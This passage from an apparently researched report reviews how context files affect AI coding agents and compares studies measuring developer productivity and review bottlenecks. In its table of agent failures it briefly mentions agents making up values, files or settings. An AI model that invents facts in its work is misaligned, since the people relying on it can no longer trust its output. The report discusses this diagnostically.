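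Li and colleagues told their agents to ask questions before starting. Agents do much worse when they have to notice gaps in their information themselves. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could solve and created three to five gaps in each by removing necessary facts or making requirements ambiguous or contradictory. Four models solved 67–85% of the software tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 1–9% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for it.

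Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent couldn't guess its way past, and counted a task as failed if even one remained. Their figures therefore show how badly things can go but don't measure how often they do, and newer models have come out since. One finding is still useful because it illustrates how an agent, like a developer, often discovers what it doesn't know only after it starts looking. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it could read just the request.

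In both experiments, the agent could also ask someone who had all the answers. In a company, the one person who knows why London works differently may have left, or the accountants may not have decided. Such unwritten knowledge builds up over the years, which may be one reason agents help less in some older codebases. People in many other occupations rely on it too.

### One request with more and less context

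Suppose a team only tells the agent, "Some invoices have the wrong date. Please fix this." The agent may find the line that takes the date from the server's clock, but it has nothing to confirm that this line is the cause. It might switch every invoice to the customer's local time, or decide that the problem is the order of the day and month.

Someone now gives the agent a command that reproduces the failure by creating a New York invoice at nine in the evening on 31 March. They explain that the invoice shows 1 April when it should show 31 March. The agent can run the command, follow it to the right line and check its repair. A poor repair could still pass, such as one that simply subtracts four hours from the server's time. In winter, New York is five hours behind the server, so an invoice created at half past eleven in the evening on 31 January would show 1 February.

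The team therefore writes an acceptance test with both the March and the January invoice. The agent now has to convert the time properly, and both dates come out right. Every test passes, but the repaired program gives the wrong date to a London invoice created at two in the morning on 1 April, when it is nine in the evening on 31 March in New York. It dates the invoice 31 March, whereas the old program dated it correctly.

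The team can prevent this by telling the agent one local rule, that an invoice carries the date at the office that issues it. The agent can then look up each office's time zone, use it in the fix and add a London invoice to the tests. If the program doesn't record which office issued an invoice, the agent can ask the team about that specifically.

These additions all fit in a short paragraph and a small test. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) reports that a short text can help with this sort of code. Its author gave five models a 267-word specification for 50 tasks involving money, time, repeated requests and access rights. With the specification, every model produced fewer defects of the types studied, and the improvement was largest where the models were weakest.

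### Writing, testing and pruning context

A team can work through the following steps, starting with a single task and then moving to the context file.

1. Write the request for a capable person who has never seen the project. Describe what happens now, what should happen, how to reproduce the problem, how you will check the result and what must stay the same.
2. Let the agent read the relevant code, then have it list its questions and assumptions before it edits anything. Someone who knows the business should answer them. If an answer will matter again, write it down.
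3. Keep the context file to things that agents often need and can't easily find, such as an unusual command, a warning about slow tests or the rule about offices and dates. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out whatever the project's general introduction already covers.
4. Turn a rule into a test or an automatic check where you can. The London invoice in the test suite will catch a mistake even if an agent ignores the rule.
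5. Try each rule on tasks where it applies, with and without the rule, starting from the same code. Repeat each run several times, because results vary.
6. Remove a rule when agents do the same without it, when a check already enforces it, or when the code has changed. Update the file in the same pull request as the code it describes.

The fifth step is more practical than testing the file as a whole. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point change in success would take 120–200 tasks, which few teams could manage. A single rule can have a much larger effect on the behaviour it concerns. If the agent uses New York time for London invoices in all five runs without the rule, and in none of the five with it, the team has good reason to keep the rule.

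Large projects may need more background than one file can sensibly hold. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a multiplayer simulation of 108,000 lines of code, built with Claude Code. Every session loaded a file of about 660 lines, and agents could look up 34 other documents when a task called for them. The document on how the program saves players' progress came up in 74 sessions, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in saving over that period. The paper has no comparison with work done without the documents. Together with the instructions for specialised agents, the documents were about a quarter as long as the code, and someone had to keep all of this material up to date.

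Someone should be responsible for pruning instruction files, because they tend to grow. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites evidence that people rarely delete old instructions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) recommends reviewing a file after agents make errors, after the codebase changes, and at regular intervals. The lines most worth checking are those an agent will act on. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines three kinds, which are commands to run, locations to go to, and procedures to follow.

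When an agent fails, it is easy to blame the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with reports from practitioners, and concluded that many apparent failures of the model start elsewhere in the system. Some signs point to missing context in particular:

| What the team sees | What was probably missing |
|---|---|
| The agent searches for a long time or edits the wrong part of the program | A failure it can reproduce, or a pointer to the code |
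| The agent makes up a value, a file or a setting | A fact it could not find |
| Repeated runs of one request produce programs that behave differently | A decision about what the program should do |
| Reviewers keep asking for the same correction although the tests pass | A written convention, or a check that enforces it |
| The agent reports that its instructions conflict with the code | An up-to-date context file |
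| The change works for New York and breaks London | A business rule that nobody wrote down |

The team can test whether missing context caused a failure by supplying the missing fact and running the task again from the same starting code. If the agent still fails after several tries, the task may be too hard for it, and another rule would only make the instruction file longer. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* likewise advises against turning a failure into a rule before establishing that the instructions contributed to it. Safeguards can also cause new failures. Some of the 118 agent failures logged in the case study *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) began with the fix for an earlier one.

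## Measuring how much more developers produce

Suppose the billing team merged 100 pull requests in April, before it had agents, and 150 in October. Agents may not have caused the whole increase. The team may also have hired someone, started a project that needed many small changes, or begun splitting its work more finely. To measure what agents added, the team would have to compare October's output with what the same people would have produced that month without agents. Nobody can observe that second figure, so researchers estimate it from other developers, other periods or other tasks, and the measured gain depends heavily on which they use.

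### Choices that change the answer

The measured increase depends heavily on the unit of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company between early 2025 and April 2026. Commits per developer rose to 1.9 times their earlier level, pull requests to 2.1 times and lines changed to 2.4 times. Measures closer to the finished product tend to rise less. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that, across 718 firms, gains in coding only partly reached the finished software.

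Some popular figures measure the share of code that AI writes rather than throughput. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. A team could reach that share without producing any more than before.

Time savings must be converted into output gains before studies that time tasks can be compared with studies that count output. If each task takes 20% less time, a developer can finish 25% more tasks in a day, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If each task takes half the time, the developer can finish twice as many.

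The comparison group matters because work changes for many reasons at once. Awan found that reviews also became more permissive in repositories without agents, so a simple before-and-after study would have attributed too much of the change to agents. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because keen users may have been more productive to begin with. At He and colleagues' company, the early adopters produced far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI.

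A short study can also miss how the effect changes over time. An earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that open-source projects produced more commits and lines of code at first, but the gain was gone by the third month. Other gains take time to appear, because people have to learn the tool and reorganise their work around it.

Finally, the measured saving depends on who selects the tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. The whole list takes 16 hours instead of 20, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the last two out of an experiment to avoid having to do them by hand, the measured saving will be 5%. If a researcher examines only those two because they are the ones the developer gave to AI, the measured saving will be 80%, or a fivefold speed-up.

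### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, probably the best-known result in this field. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average. They listed the tasks first, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

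METR defined the tasks before randomly assigning each one to allow or disallow AI, so that longer code or more pull requests would not count as higher productivity. It measured the effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it.

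The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Economics experts had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

The tools have changed so much since the study that the slowdown it found is out of date. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers knew them thoroughly, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not apply to developers in general or to future models. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because many later claims about productivity are based on what developers believe.

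*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect.

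METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

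The experiment missed the tasks and people with the most to gain, which probably lowered the estimates, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger. It also thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to posts that present the 18% as proof of a productivity boost. These posts leave out the interval, the smaller result for new developers, and METR's view that the experiment had failed to give a reliable answer.

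METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, it used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that the staff did these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The transcripts cover only work that staff chose to give to Claude Code, including some they would not otherwise have done, and the model usually estimated longer times than the staff did.

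METR's survey of technical workers, whose median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, has similar weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

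But people sometimes underestimate their gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), an early experiment with GitHub Copilot on one set task, measured a gain of 55.8%, while participants guessed 35%. So it isn't safe to correct a self-reported gain by subtracting the 40 or so points by which METR's first participants overestimated.

The newest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse. But the trial compared two models on one task, so it didn't measure how much faster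 either group was than people without AI.

### A company that ordered a doubling

He and colleagues avoided the problem of recruiting volunteers by using a company's records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

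It reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output by slightly more, so the increase was not a result of hiring more productive people.

To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, staggered because developers began using Cursor or Claude Code in different months. The comparison group in any month was colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. The researchers kept the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never appeared in the tools' usage logs. Their main model has this form:

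log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + jump at adoption + b × log(1 + lines AI had written for that developer so far)

The developer's usual level controls for lasting differences between people, and the effect of the month for anything that affected everyone at once. The last two terms measure the gain from AI. Adoption raised output by about 12%, and by April 2026 accumulated use had added roughly another 31%. Together they multiply output by 1.46, the researchers' main estimate.

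This is a causal effect only if adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The accumulated-use term is weaker evidence, because developers who produce more for other reasons will also have AI write more lines. He and colleagues are more confident in its direction than in its size.

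Other reasonable methods give quite different answers from the same records:

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, relative to no adoption or to early 2025 |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no comparison group | 2.09 times |
| Jump at adoption plus accumulated use, with an effect for each month | 1.46 times |
| One average step at adoption, with a single shift after the order to double output | 1.42 times |
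| One average step at adoption, with an effect for each month | 1.22 times |
| One average step, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14 or 1.18 times, depending on the method |

In staggered comparisons, early adopters who are still improving make a poor baseline for later adopters, so the methods in the last row use only people who have not yet started as the baseline. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that both are too low. By early 2026 few non-adopters were left, and their output was rising too, so the methods attribute most of that period's growth to a general rise over time rather than to adoption.

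Some of the non-adopters were probably also using AI, since 36 of the 113 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as created by AI. Counting these 36 as adopters, and moving some other adoption dates earlier, raised the 1.42 in the table to about 1.5.

He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between about 1.5, if none of the growth shared by all developers came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did. The lower estimate assumes that accumulated use of AI caused the gains that accompanied it. If it didn't, the multiplier could be closer to 1.2.

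### When the count becomes the target

A team can easily raise its count of pull requests without doing more work. The billing team could use one pull request or 20 to replace its outdated date function in 200 files. It normally has little reason to use 20, unless its manager rewards a higher count. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

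He and colleagues checked for this in several ways. If developers had been responding to the target, output should have jumped for everyone soon after the announcement. It rose by only about 10% then, and most of the growth followed each developer's own use of AI. If developers had been splitting their work, pull requests should have become smaller. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Splitting alone would not have produced the extra lines, but they don't show that each change accomplished more, because AI can write wordy code.

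The added work wasn't mainly routine either. In He and colleagues' model, developers at April 2026 levels of AI use submit 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers classified pull requests by title, which AI may word differently, and couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside their normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

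These checks make large-scale gaming unlikely. They can't show whether customers or the company got twice as much from the software.

The gain also varied with how much people used AI and with their role. Developers in the top quarter for AI use produced about three times as much nine months after adopting it, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. Some people may have used AI heavily because they were already having a productive year. Engineers of different seniority gained about equally, but managers gained 86%, possibly because AI let people who had rarely written code contribute more.

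Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. The gain may be smaller in older repositories because they depend more on undocumented knowledge or because they use older technology, and the study can't separate these explanations. The company's best results are therefore a poor guide to what a team would gain on a program that has been in use for fifteen years.

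### What happened to review

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, because it had more developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The company coped largely by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% before the change to 21% at the end. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

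Pull requests labelled as AI-created took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rush. Overall waiting times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this more thorough kind of review.

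The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed about flat, falling slightly. Developers were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than busier repairing mistakes.

The flat share of pull requests that are reverted is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against slower damage. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. Many faults are fixed later instead, or stay hidden. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, a flat share also means about three times as many reverts.

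The count of merged pull requests did not reflect this change in who checked the code, or the cost of the tools. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company that sets an output target could also track these costs and the depth of human review.

### Comparing engineers with themselves at Microsoft

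*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) had a much larger sample, 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. Nearly all of them could already use Copilot, so the researchers couldn't run a normal trial. Taking Copilot away from some engineers would have measured the effect of losing a familiar tool. Instead, the researchers compared weeks in which an engineer used Copilot a lot with weeks in which the same engineer didn't use it.

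Busy weeks could distort this comparison, because an engineer who spends longer coding will probably use Copilot more and finish more work. Heilman and colleagues therefore held constant the time each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks of no use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of heavy use. Because these figures compare output for the same amount of working time, they leave out any benefit from finishing early.

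The researchers then tested other explanations for the pattern:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers used more AI of every kind in productive weeks | Use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Teams and similar programs | At most about 3% more pull requests |
| The whole team had a deadline | Pull requests by the engineer's teammates | 1–2% more |
| Engineers wrote more by reviewing less | Reviews the engineer gave | These rose too |
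| A productive spell lasted several weeks | Copilot use in the week before and the week after | Neither predicted more pull requests |
| Engineers split their work | Pull requests touching seven or more files | 70% more in weeks of heavy use |
| The work was easier | Pull requests other than settings and documentation alone | 58% more in weeks of heavy use |
| The result depended on how they measured use | Days of use instead of number of interactions | 54% more in weeks with the most days of use |

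These are strong checks, but Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out some differences from week to week. In some weeks an engineer may be more motivated, or may have clear, straightforward coding tasks that suit Copilot and would have gone quickly anyway.

Copilot's average effect is also lower than 40.5%, because engineers didn't use it at all in about a third of their weeks. If I weight the three gains by how often each level of use occurred, the average across all weeks is about 23%, even assuming that Copilot caused the whole difference.

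*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a later Microsoft study, examined the company's rollout of two newer tools, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which are agents that developers run by typing commands. The study used the output of engineers who tried neither tool to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the tools. Between January and April 2026, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

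The gain did not clearly fade over the four months. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, before it began, and found no effect, as expected. They also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this second result as an association, since engineers may have had easier tasks in the weeks when they used the agents more.

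Their 24% gain is relative to engineers who already had Copilot in their editors, so it isn't the full gain over working without AI. Microsoft employees wrote both studies. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that this may have influenced their choices. The company that He and colleagues studied had no part in analysing its data, which makes their broadly similar result more reassuring.

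### Why the results differ

The table also includes an older result from Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), who combined experiments at three companies that gave randomly chosen developers an autocomplete tool.

| Study | Design | Tools | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | Experiment on one set task | Copilot autocomplete | Published 2023 | 55.8% gain |
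| Cui and colleagues | Random access for 4,867 developers | Autocomplete | Published 2025 | 26% more completed tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | Random assignment of 246 tasks | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | February–June 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR, second trial | Random assignment of over 800 tasks | Agents of late 2025 | From August 2025 | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones; neither clearly different from zero |
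| Heilman and colleagues | Same engineers in different weeks | Copilot in the editor | February–December 2025 | 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy use |
| He and colleagues | Staggered difference-in-differences | Cursor and Claude Code | January 2024–April 2026 | 1.46 times the pull requests; 2.09 times before adjustment |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Adopters against a prediction from non-adopters | Claude Code and Copilot CLI | January–April 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests |
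| METR, transcripts | Estimates by a language model | Claude Code | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times as fast on assisted tasks |
| METR, survey | Self-reports | Any AI tools | February–April 2026 | 3 times the speed, 1.4–2 times the value |
| METR, fixed task | Random choice of model | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | Published November 2026 | 1.8 times as fast |

The largest figures come from people's own estimates and from tasks they had chosen to give to AI. Estimates based on company records are lower because they cover whole weeks or months of work, including tasks where AI helped little. METR's second trial probably errs the other way and understates the gain, because its participants kept out tasks where AI would have helped most.

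Some of the remaining differences are smaller than they look. Taking 18% less time per task is equivalent to finishing 22% more tasks in the same time, which is close to Murphy-Hill and colleagues' 24%. Cui and colleagues estimated 26%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%, a range that includes most of the estimates from company records.

The type of code probably accounts for part of the gap between METR's first trial and the later results. METR's participants worked on mature projects, and research by He and colleagues found little gain in older repositories even with much better tools. The tools must matter too, but these studies can't show how much, because the people, tasks and methods also changed.

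No study in the table compares the agents of late 2026 with working without AI, and the newest company data end in April. The current gain may well be larger than these estimates. It will also be harder to measure, because fewer developers are willing to work without AI. A company can still learn something about its next tool by deciding beforehand what to measure and giving the tool to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others.

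## Tracing the gain from written code to released software

The company studies mostly counted merged pull requests, but customers get those changes only when they are released. If a billing team merges 50% more pull requests, customers may get 50% more improvements, or they may get about as many as before because the extra changes are stuck at a later stage or don't do anything customers would notice.

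### Why more code may not mean more software

Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week, and the two people who know its billing system can review 20. AI agents then help the team write 40. If the reviewers still get through 20, customers still get 20 changes a week, and the review queue grows by 20 a week. Writing code even faster would make the queue grow faster without getting more changes to customers.

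Economists call this the weak-link argument. When every stage of production is necessary, the slowest one limits the output of the whole chain, and speeding up the others adds little. But developers with time to spare can write better tests, which make a change quicker to review, or do some of the reviewing themselves. So part of a gain at one stage usually carries over to the next. The share that carries over is called the pass-through. If a team writes 100% more code and finishes 20% more changes, the pass-through is 20%.

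### From commits to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues measured how the gain shrinks on its way to users, with data on more than 100,000 developers who work on public GitHub projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a worse comparison group, since many of them may have been using AI privately. The researchers then compared how far each person's weekly output moved from its earlier average. These are the increases 21–30 weeks after adoption:

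| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | about 30% |

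Only about a sixth of the total gain survives from commits to releases. AI code is often wordier, which inflates the counts of lines and files, but this can't explain why the gain keeps shrinking after the commit stage. The gain also shrinks for autocomplete users, who accept or reject each suggestion themselves.

The percentages weight occasional contributors and full-time developers equally. Synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so a company should probably expect a gain closer to 62%. The estimates may also be too high if some people adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but people who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, made 23% more commits. A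 bias of that size would matter little for a 109% gain in commits.

The result for releases is less certain. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's synchronous agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a team that publishes every two weeks can put more into each release without publishing more often.

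Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and the number of new apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly from a long decline. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

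Developers may be publishing apps that few people want, or people may not have time to find and try them. The researchers can't tell which. Their figures also leave out software that companies build for their own use and improvements to existing apps.

### What happened inside companies

Chen and Stratton studied companies directly, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Like He and colleagues, they use a staggered difference-in-differences design, but they compare firms instead of developers.

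After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted completed features and projects, as well as issues marked as resolved in Jira, an issue tracker. Teams mark an issue as resolved once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly, but chance could explain the increases, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. These counts would miss a gain if issues had become larger, so the researchers also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found that the average had not changed.

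Much of the extra work seems to have gone into review. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), the paper reports that reviews took 49% longer and included 35% more comments. Reviewers asked for revisions on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. The pull requests were no larger, so the agents' drafts may have needed more correction.

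Reviewers may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told the researchers that after AI-generated code caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring senior staff to approve such code. Only one person could approve changes on this engineer's project, and that person looked at the engineer's work about once a week.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the new estimates:

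| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 36% more |
| Resolved issues | No clear change, at most 12% more | 13.7% more, borderline significance |
| Time in review | 49% longer | 56% longer from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | 35% more | 39% more |

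The new estimate for finished work is higher than the old upper limit. Newer agents may have contributed to the increase, but the set of firms also changed. If the estimate is right, a little under a third of the gain in code now reaches finished work, so it is no longer accurate to say that agents produce more code but no more software.

The firms also moved people towards review. Woodruff reports that labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 23% while labour spent on review rose by 43%. The company that He and colleagues studied instead let more changes through without human review.

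In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% for all staff, but their estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, found few layoffs but reduced hiring, which could take a while to show up in staff numbers.

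### A formula for pass-through

Demirer and colleagues describe the shrinking gain with a standard production function from economics. The output of a stage, y, depends on the work that arrives from the stage before, x, and the effort people put in at this stage, e. For example, x could be code and e the effort of reviewing it:

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is the weight on the arriving work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for scarce review. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. As σ approaches 0, extra code becomes useless without a matching increase in review.

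Now suppose AI multiplies x by A while e stays the same. The new output is:

[αA^ρx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ)

To get the gain, divide this by the old output. It helps to write θ for the arriving work's share of the original sum in brackets, αx^ρ / [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]. The effort's share is then 1 − θ, and output grows by a factor of:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

For small changes, 1% more arriving work raises the stage's output by about θ%.

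With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, ρ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If the team doubles its code, A^ρ = 2^(−3) = 0.125. The sum in brackets is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and 0.5625^(−1/3) is about 1.21, so twice the code gives 21% more output at the next stage. For the stage after that, A is 1.21, and the same calculation gives about 1.09, a gain of 9%. If the team could produce unlimited code, A^ρ would fall to zero, and output at the next stage would rise by a factor of 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, so the gain there can be at most 26%.

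The elasticity matters most when the increase in code is large. These are the gains at the next stage when θ is 0.5:

| σ | Twice the code | Eight times the code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 137% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 183% | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit their data best, though a θ of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easier. With their values, doubling the code raises output by 43% at the next stage and 25% at the stage after that, and unlimited code raises output at the next stage by at most 59%. They chose the values to match the results for autocomplete, which directly affects only the writing of code. Starting from 228% more lines, the formula gives about 9% more releases five stages later, close to the measured 10%. It is less accurate in the middle of the chain, where it gives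 about 19% more pull requests, compared with a measured increase of 11%.

With the same values, the model greatly underestimates how much synchronous agents raise files, commits and pull requests. The researchers expected this, because agents also help directly at those stages. They call the model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive. The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas the firms in Chen and Stratton's data moved people into review.

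### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated from this that the amount of research each person gets done had probably more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only that half, and that people divide their time to produce the most research. If σ is 1, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. For σ between 0.5 and 2, the factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

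It varies so little because people can shift time between tasks. If σ is 0.5, producing eight times the code requires coding about 23 times as fast, because people now spend 17% of their time on code instead of 50%. They spend the other 83% on the rest of their work, which grows to 1.66 times its earlier amount. Eight times the code and 1.66 times everything else give 1/(0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66) = 2.75 times the research. If people had not shifted any time, eight times the code would have given 1.78 times the research, which is the 78% gain in the table above.

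Kwa also uses the eightfold increase to set a lower limit on σ. If σ were 0, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. If σ were 0.3, they would have to code about 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Anthropic could check this estimate by measuring how much time its researchers still spend on code.

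Kwa's elasticity is compatible with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, because the two measure different things. Theirs describes how well more code can make up for less human effort in turning that code into a commit, a pull request or a release. Kwa's describes how well more code can make up for less of everything else in a researcher's job, such as thinking and running experiments. Anthropic's figure also counts merged code, which has already passed whatever review the company gives it. Neither analysis therefore supports putting Kwa's elasticity into the pass-through formula to predict releases.

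Kwa's result depends more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. With σ at 1, research output more than doubles only if useful code has grown more than fourfold. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4-fold, and the research gain to about 2.1-fold.

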